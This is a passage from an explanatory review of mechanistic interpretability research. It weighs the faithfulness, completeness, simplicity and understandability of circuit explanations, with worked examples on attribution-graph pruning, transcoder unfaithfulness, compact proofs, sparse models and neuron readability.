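- Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for, by whatever mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues call this sufficiency.
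- Simplicity is how few parts and steps it has.
- Understandability is how well a person can follow it and use it.

An explanation can have any one of the four without the other three. Here are four invented explanations of why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "95" to "36+59=":

| Explanation | Its only virtue |
|---|---|
| A printout of a tenth of the model's weights | Faithful |
| A second network of millions of unlabelled features that gives the same answers by another method | Complete |
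| "Feature 877 did it", when feature 877 has no label and had no effect | Simple |
| A long, clear textbook chapter on column addition that stops before the tens | Understandable |

A wrong explanation is more plausible when it has several virtues at once. A two-line description of column addition ("add the last digits, carry the one, add the tens") is simple, understandable and gives the right answer to every sum, but it isn't how Haiku adds. Ameisen and colleagues found that one path computes the last digit, others estimate the size of the sum, and the model combines the results near the end. In column addition, the tens depend on the carry from the last digits, but when the researchers suppressed Haiku's features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened while the features for a sum of about 92 stayed mostly intact.

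### How pruning works

Pruning makes a graph simpler but less complete. The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and deletes the lowest-ranked ones, then does the same with edges. Suppose a graph has five nodes: the input "Dallas", a "Texas" feature, a "Houston" feature, an error node and the output "Austin". If the "Houston" feature ranks lowest and is deleted, the graph no longer shows its influence on the output.

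The algorithm first converts each edge into a share of its target's input, ignoring signs:

| From | To | Edge | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | Texas | 8 | 0.8 |
| Error | Texas | 2 | 0.2 |
| "Dallas" | Houston | 4 | 1.0 |
| "Dallas" | "Austin" | 2 | 0.2 |
| Texas | "Austin" | 5 | 0.5 |
| Houston | "Austin" | −3 | 0.3 |

It then adds up the strengths of all the paths from each node to the output. If $A$ is the matrix of shares, $A^2$ contains the two-step paths, $A^3$ the three-step paths, and so on. The total is

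$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. "Dallas" has one direct path and two indirect ones, so its influence is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 + 1.0 \times 0.3 = 0.9$. Texas has an influence of 0.5, Houston 0.3 and the error node $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. In a graph with several candidate outputs, the algorithm weights each one by its probability.

The four influences add up to 1.8. "Dallas" ranks first and accounts for 50% of the total. Adding Texas, which ranks second, brings the share to 78%, and adding Houston brings it to 94%. The default threshold is 80%, so the algorithm keeps "Dallas", Texas and the output, and deletes Houston and the error node.

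Finally, it recalculates the shares in the smaller graph and scores each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they make up 98% of the total score. Here it keeps all three remaining edges, because even the weakest has 17% of the total. In a real graph, this step removes thousands of tiny edges that together make up the last 2%.

The pruned example is easy to read, but it no longer shows that anything was working against "Austin". Houston's negative edge was more than half as strong as the positive edge from Texas. Ameisen and colleagues say that they chose the thresholds by hand and that the choice is arbitrary.

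Ranking connections by their influence on a prompt does avoid one problem with ranking them by raw weight. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that weights that help a model and weights that hurt it occur at every size. Keeping only the largest weights could therefore miss important circuits.

### What the scores measure

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and input tokens rather than error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. One of them, the replacement score, is the fraction of influence from input to output that travels entirely through features. In the unpruned example it is 0.9, because the other 0.1 starts at the error node.

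The completeness score gives partial credit. It takes the share of each node's input that does not come from errors and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

Here $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$ (1 for the output), and $e_t$ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes. Only the Texas node has any input from error nodes, so the score is $(1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3)/1.8 \approx 0.94$.

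After pruning, deleted nodes count as errors. The example's replacement score falls to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, and its completeness falls to $(0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.8)/1.5 \approx 0.73$.

Long paths lower the replacement score much more than they lower completeness, because a single error anywhere on a path disqualifies the whole path. For a sentence about telephone interviews with patent examiners, Ameisen and colleagues report completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Path length could account for nearly all of the gap between completeness and replacement. If 80% of the input at every step is free of errors, the replacement score for a path of average cross-layer length, 2.3 steps, would be $0.8^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. At 78% and the per-layer average of 3.7 steps, it would be about 0.40.

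The researchers found that they could generally cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing only 20% of completeness. This is a good tradeoff, but it gets worse as pruning continues. On their acronym prompt, pruning from 236 nodes to 137 reduced completeness by 0.04, pruning from 137 to 55 reduced it by another 0.13, and pruning from 55 to 27 reduced it by another 0.12. The last cut lost about ten times as much completeness per node removed as the first.

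The trade-off between faithfulness and simplicity also depends on how concentrated the influence is. In the image-generating model studied in *DifFRACT*, graphs for image features had a median of 310 nodes after pruning, while graphs for text features had a median of 493, although the text graphs were smaller before pruning. Influence on the text features was spread more evenly, so it took more nodes to account for 80% of it.

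Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure such scores for the short diagrams they publish, because the diagrams deliberately omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem".

Neither score tests whether the features do what the original model does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore treats the replacement score as a measure of how well transcoders reconstruct each layer, and separately measures how well the whole replacement model stands in for the original. One can improve while the other gets worse. *The Circuits Research Landscape* describes fine-tuning GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The gap between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

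### A replacement model with other mechanisms

Different procedures can produce the same output, as any programmer who has compared sorting algorithms knows. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example of a transcoder that learns the wrong procedure. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values:

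$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on varied lists finds these same two parts. Olah then repeated one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once. This reduced activity because one feature could replace three, but the original network processes the repeated list in the same way as any other.

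Olah removed the extra feature by also training the transcoder to match how the network's output changes when its input changes slightly. He calls this result preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where superposition blurs these changes. He also notes that a transcoder can differ only so much from the network's computation, because it has to reproduce the output of every layer and not just the final answer.

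Cross-layer transcoders can more easily depart from the model's actual computation, since one feature can write to many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a two-layer network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs and answers "true" if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second checks whether both pairs differ.

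The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on this transcoder would have no error nodes but would omit half the algorithm. Per-layer transcoders captured both steps.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of the vectors a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features that each write one of those vectors have a total of 4. Reusing an early feature therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new one for a later step.

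The researchers saw signs of the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, which completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". With per-layer transcoders, the graph combined general features for lists of present-tense verbs with features for forms of "sell". With a cross-layer transcoder, the completion looked like pure memorisation. Suppressing the verb features made the model write "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so these features apparently do something general. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer version could be right.

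Ameisen and colleagues measured the problem more broadly by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. Larger transcoders reconstructed the model's activity better, but were slightly less faithful in the direction of these effects and much less faithful in their size. The graph's edges are still informative. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off.

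There is also some evidence that transcoders find the right features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a model built so that its true features were known. The vectors written by transcoder features had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, which is far from exact but better than the 0.47 for sparse autoencoders, the main alternative.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a circuit explanation is first of all an explanation of the substitute. This weakness has little to do with human comprehension, since a machine that could read every node of the unpruned graph would still inherit the substitute's mistakes. Making circuits easier to read can even add mistakes. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports that a different method, designed to produce small circuits, produced misleading ones, and it warns against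 judging circuits only by their size and task performance.

### Helixes and lookup tables

A graph can also go wrong by breaking one smooth structure into many pieces. Addition is the best-known case. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number $a$ roughly as a point on a helix, a combination of a straight line and several circles:

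$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each circle works like a clock face. On the circle with a period of 10, every unit is a turn of 36 degrees. The number 36 ends up at 216 degrees and 59 at 324, which add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of the sum, 95. The other circles and the line supply the rest of the answer.

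To check that the models use the helix, the researchers ran a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the model's representation of that number with a point on the fitted helix for the right one. In GPT-J, this had 86% of the effect of copying over the full representation, compared with 73% for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. In the same model, they found that attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helixes, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer. They could not isolate the exact step in which the MLPs combine the two numbers, and they say this may be only one of several methods the models use.

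Ameisen and colleagues' graphs of addition contain lookup-table features but no helix. Part of the reason is mathematical. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If $h(x, y)$ is the total for the problem $x + y$, then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because each side contains the same four numbers in the same positions. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no single step can produce a feature for "the sum is 5". Some intermediate step is necessary, and in the transcoder it takes the form of a lookup table.

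The two accounts may both be true. They concern different models, and Ameisen and colleagues regard them as complementary, treating the lookup features as coarse and fine versions of the clock calculation. Some of their important features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit the helix. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their less important periodic features may be artefacts, and that their features may not be the most economical way to divide up the computation.

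*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of a graph that is correct but needlessly complicated. It examines how Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of a fixed width, which requires counting the characters since the last break. Ten features track this count, each active over a different range, such as 35 to 55 characters. The model's average activity at each count from 1 to 150 traces a single smooth curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. The ten features approximate this curve as a series of straight segments would.

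The next step was easier to understand once the curve was known. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for the line width, which shows how much room is left on the line. Described in terms of features, the same step is a long list of interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra difficulty a "complexity tax" on an explanation that may still be true. They found no general way to avoid it, and their first attempts to find the structure without features had failed.

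Olah worries less about simplicity than about faithfulness, because a complicated but faithful explanation can still teach people true things. But complexity that the explanation adds can make it unusable for a reader with limited working memory. It also makes the size of a graph a poor measure of how complicated the model's computation is.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) score explanations without asking anyone whether they make sense. They use each explanation to prove that a model reaches a certain accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof of high accuracy.

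Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The models worked by attending more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copying whatever they attended to.

Each proof consists of a calculation on the model's weights that gives a minimum accuracy and an argument that this minimum always holds. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations in the calculation. Where the explanation leaves something out, the calculation has to use the worst case.

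| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model as three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the interpretation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without allowing for parts that barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

Knowing that the model consists of separate paths made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 lowered it by another 25 points. The proofs in the last two rows are the same length, so the difference between their guarantees comes from knowing which parts of the model barely vary. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted the interpretation more closely. In these models at least, more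 faithful explanations gave better proofs, and shorter proofs required more understanding of the model.

The main obstacle was noise, small leftovers with no pattern that anyone could describe. The weights that determine attention are a product of four matrices, and one simple pattern in that product is about 620 times as strong as the next. Simplifying each matrix separately saves the work of multiplying them out, but the proof's error bound must then cover the worst way the four small errors could combine. That bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

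The same thing happens with a sum of ten errors, each either +1 or −1. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 3, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 10. A tighter bound requires showing why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason that a person could understand. They suggest accepting estimates of what typically happens instead of worst-case guarantees.

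Researchers have since used the approach on other small networks. Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross applied it to one-layer transformers that do modular addition. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the group found that the MLPs carry out a form of numerical integration. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists further work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations found by any method, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. But even the two-million-step proof is short only for a computer. Nobody could follow it line by line, although the idea behind it can be stated in a sentence.

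### Computations with no short description

The problem with noise suggests a more general argument that some faithful explanations can't be short. There are $2^{1000}$ possible tables of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, but fewer than $2^{990}$ descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one table in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. If part of a language model resembles a random table of this kind, any much shorter description of it must leave something out or get something wrong, no matter how skilled the reader is.

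The counting argument is correct for tables chosen at random, but a trained model may be far more regular, because training favours patterns that work on many inputs. Failing to find a short description also doesn't show that none exists. Before anyone found the curve in Haiku's character counts, the ten features might have looked like the shortest account available. No general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary computation, so whether any particular large model has a short description will probably remain an open question.

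Some parts of a model are surely hard to compress, because many facts are arbitrary. No rule predicts that the capital of Texas is Austin, for example. But a person can still describe the mechanism briefly, as looking up a state's capital, and understand it without knowing all 50 capitals.

A more practical reply is that an explanation only has to be faithful for a stated purpose and range of inputs. *How far can observation take us* defines the weakest version of this standard, observational faithfulness, which requires a simplified circuit to give the same output as the full model for every input in a given set. Column addition would pass this test for any model that adds correctly, even if the model uses a different method, so explaining how the model works requires a stricter test, such as agreement under interventions.

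The purpose also determines how much error is acceptable. In Gross and colleagues' experiment, the shortest useful proofs show that the model is usually right, but they cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 100.

It is hard to decide which inputs a faithful explanation must cover. A reader of the paper on cross-layer transcoders commented that faithfulness is about how a replacement model behaves on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still work differently. The reader left the definition open, but cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs. Even this narrower standard is demanding for safety, because dangerous behaviour may appear only on inputs that nobody thought to include.

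An explanation can be accurate for one kind of text and fail on another, as Haiku's line breaking shows. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes how the counting heads normally look back to the last line break. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, some of these heads also looked at "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive pairs were mainly ones that occur in computer code, where "@@" can mark the place to start counting again. An account of the heads based only on prose would have missed this exception. The researchers found it by checking what the same heads do in other kinds of text.

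## Whether explanations must grow with the model

The premise that faithful explanations grow with the model could refer to four different quantities:

- the number of features in the dictionary, meaning all the features a transcoder has learned
- the number of features active on a prompt
- the number of nodes needed to explain one behaviour
- the number of behaviours worth explaining

One model could have a dictionary a thousand times as large as another's and still get from Dallas to Austin in the same two steps, by way of Texas. A single explanation becomes harder to follow only if the behaviour it covers needs more nodes. Growth in other quantities, such as dictionary size, gives analysts more to look up, more to filter out or more explanations to read.

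### Dictionaries and active features

The number of features in a dictionary is partly the analyst's choice. Anthropic's 2023 paper "Towards Monosemanticity" split the same layer of 512 neurons into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features. The 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder are therefore a poor measure of how many concepts Haiku uses.

An MLP may not need more features than it has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress extra concepts into the residual stream, where space is scarcer, and that also compressing them in the MLPs would cause too much interference. One piece of evidence is that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts found fewer working parts than there were MLP neurons. If Linsefors is right, the number of neurons limits the size of the dictionary, though larger models have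 more neurons.

The number of active features also depends on how researchers train the transcoder, since a stronger penalty on activity leaves fewer of them. A fair comparison between models therefore has to hold accuracy fixed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the group's first post on the forum LessWrong, compared neurons this way in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay on at each token to keep the loss, a measure of prediction error, from rising by more than 2.9%.

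| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 100× | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 23× | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 7× | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 4× | 1.4× |

In all four families, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the model. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons, compared with 37.9% for the smallest, but it had 36 times as many neurons in total.

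The test was probably somewhat stricter for the larger models. They usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute increase. The counts also cover everything a model does at a token, including handling grammar and punctuation and predicting the topic. An explanation of one behaviour needs only the neurons that affect that behaviour.

### Models with few connections

Researchers can also train a model so that its circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survived. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the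 model to spread one concept over many neurons.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when all nodes outside it were fixed at their average activity. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss.

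The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

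Small circuits were still slow to read. The researchers chose three that looked simple and spent about a day on each. That time included removing unnecessary nodes and checking descriptions with interventions, so it isn't directly comparable with the one to two hours quoted for an attribution graph. Even the bracket circuit is less isolated than it looks in its diagram. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description have another 1,217.

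When the researchers widened a model without increasing its number of nonzero weights, it became more capable and its circuits became smaller, so a larger model can have shorter explanations for the same tasks. Allowing more nonzero weights while keeping the total size fixed also improved capability, but it made the circuits larger.

Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many individual weights in these models have a clear meaning, unlike those in dense models, but it also used small models.

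Sparse models may not always be so inefficient. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, started from mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP into many smaller networks called experts and use only a few for each token. Schug shrank each expert to a single neuron and removed the usual nonlinear step, which improved both efficiency and interpretability.

To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with connections that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. However, the sparse model is also a stand-in for the dense model, so it raises the same doubts about faithfulness as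 a transcoder does.

All of this concerns simple tasks. For complex behaviour in more capable models, Gao and colleagues expect "extremely large and complicated circuits" even under optimistic assumptions. They also think some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

### Circuits made of neurons

Dense models may also have smaller circuits than researchers thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the team that built ADAG, traced circuits through a model's own MLP neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after a final matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activity before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate of each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with circuits built from learned features.

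The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" or "has". The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb ($m$) and scored each circuit by

$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every node is at its average activity. If the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing and 4.2 with the circuit alone, the score is 3.2/4, or 0.8. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score. The researchers call this score faithfulness, but it measures only whether the circuit reproduces the model's preference.

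Neurons are part of the original model, so a neuron circuit has no error nodes from an imperfect transcoder. But the connections between neurons were far less compact. Starting with the 1,000 most influential neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to score above 0.8.

They also traced the Dallas question, found 257 important neurons and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. The hand-picked explanation in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, had 26 nodes. The similar sizes are only weak evidence that explanations stay the same length as models grow, because people chose how many nodes to show. A better test would trace the same behaviour in small and large models of one family and compare how many nodes each explanation needs to reach the same score.

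Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The claim that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish that neurons are polysemantic, argued in an essay published on 15 October 2026 that the field had misread the evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Neurons in these models can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is a pole. The essay mentions similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier language model, even by its most generous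 measure.

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's function branches into related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

The essay's evidence on size comes mainly from an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with modern improvements to its architecture. After retraining, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. The neurons stayed readable in versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. If language models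 behave the same way, larger ones will have more parts, with finer distinctions between them, but each part will be as readable as before.

Cammarata calls the language-model audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far into the weak activations the analyst looks. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

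The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November and studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or a clearly dominant one, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate strong activations token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. Simulation is the harder test because a description like "Colorado" is enough to separate text about Colorado from random text, but not to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to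 each word.

### Replies to Goodfire

inneratom-ai took its 2.9% limit from the companion paper and questioned how general the result was. The 92.2% figure leaves out the shared expert, a part of the MLP that is always on. Including it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. The group also found that, in two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted similar tokens into the same expert. It has not run that check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

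The choice of text matters too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that people want interpretability mainly for new and unexpected behaviour, so success on familiar text is weak evidence. The post suggests testing whether an explanation predicts more than a person could from the prompt alone. It proposes using difficult text, including patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and jailbreaks. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the text collection, which gives this objection some support.

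Several well-known researchers doubted that readable neurons change the overall outlook, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of reactions collected by *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Christopher Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the outlook significantly. He also objects that the essay uses the word "readable" too broadly, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

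Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a person can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations of neurons is still an open question.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its effect is the same even though its activating texts have little in common. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Yet making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of these represented something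 related to the fact, so an analyst could read each one but would still have to work out how they combined.

### Readable parts and their connections

If neurons already have reliable descriptions, an analyst can look up a label instead of working it out. That saves time in proportion to the number of nodes. The number of possible connections grows much faster. If $n$ neurons are arranged so that each can influence all the later ones, there are

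$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible edges, or 190 for 20 neurons and 19,900 for 200. Most will be too weak to matter, but clear labels don't reduce the number that do.

Suppose a circuit has 200 neurons and 2,000 edges worth checking, and an analyst needs ten minutes to label each neuron and one minute to check each edge. Each task takes about 33 hours. Perfect ready-made labels would save half the total time, but the edges would still need checking. In practice, good labels would also speed up the checking somewhat, because an edge between "Texas" and "say Austin" is quicker to check than one between two unlabelled neurons.

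Labels also leave out how inputs combine, such as whether "say Austin" needs both "Texas" and "capital". If the remaining 2 to 4% of poles are as common in circuits as elsewhere, a circuit of 200 neurons would contain four to eight that nobody can explain, and any of them could perform an important step.

The ADAG paper (Arora et al.) similarly says of its own circuits that, after finding and verifying one, researchers still have to ask whether its steps amount to an algorithm a person would recognise and whether it applies to other outputs. The relevant neurons may also be far apart. In Llama's first layer, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position in the text more than half the time.

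### More capable models do more things

The number of behaviours worth explaining almost certainly grows with capability. A model that writes software has more of them than one that only completes sentences. Larger models can also develop new mechanisms, such as the planning ahead that Hanna and Ameisen studied in Qwen-3. It is hard to say how fast the number grows because there is no agreed way to count behaviours. Fixing a bug, for example, could count as one behaviour or as thousands.

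Shared mechanisms would slow the growth of explanations. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that the same circuit patterns appear in sparse and dense models of all sizes. If so, an analyst could learn a pattern in a small model and look for it in a large one, and might need far fewer new explanations than there are new behaviours.

The evidence therefore supports the view that explanations of a whole model must grow with the model, because larger models use more neurons at each token and do more things. It does not show that the explanation of any one behaviour must get longer. For example, an explanation of how a model names state capitals may be no longer for a larger model.

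## Testing whether a reader understands a circuit

A short explanation is useful only if somebody can learn something from it, and analysts have mostly judged that for themselves, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they estimated their success rate. A definition that others can check is that a reader understands a circuit to the extent that the explanation helps them predict what the model will do. For the Dallas example, they might have to predict:

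- the answer to a new input, such as the same question about Oakland
- the effect of an intervention, such as suppressing the "capital" features
- where the model will fail, such as which cities lead it to name the wrong capital

A reader can be good at predicting a model's outputs but bad at predicting the effects of interventions. Someone who wrongly believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds column by column will still predict its answer to 36 + 59, and only a question about an intervention will expose the mistake.

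People can predict a model's output from general knowledge. Anyone who knows the US state capitals will guess that a model asked for the capital of the state containing Oakland will answer "Sacramento", without looking at a graph. A fair test therefore has to measure how much better people predict the output with the explanation than without it.

### The feeling of understanding

People are poor judges of how well they understand a mechanism. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding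 again.

People rated their own understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it. Later researchers calculated from two of the original studies that the drop was about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. A person can therefore probably judge quite accurately whether they know the capital of Texas, but may be badly wrong about whether they know how a model retrieves it.

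People may overestimate how well they understand a device because they confuse what it does with how its parts do it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they answer the first question, which is easier, in place of the second. Circuit diagrams seem likely to encourage this. The path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin" follows the steps a person would take to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, so the diagram may feel clear to an analyst who hasn't checked any of its edges.

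Training doesn't reliably keep people from overestimating how well they understand something. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may have the same problem with their own explanations. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and recommends preregistration and formal models as ways to find out where an explanation fails. For a circuit, preregistration would mean writing down the predicted result of each intervention before running it.

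A heavy mental load may make the illusion worse, though the evidence is weak. Gaviria and Corredor had 255 students rate their understanding of historical events. Some students also had to remember patterns of dots and syllables under time pressure while doing so. The extra load had no direct effect on the illusion, but in a later exploratory analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks overestimated their understanding more.

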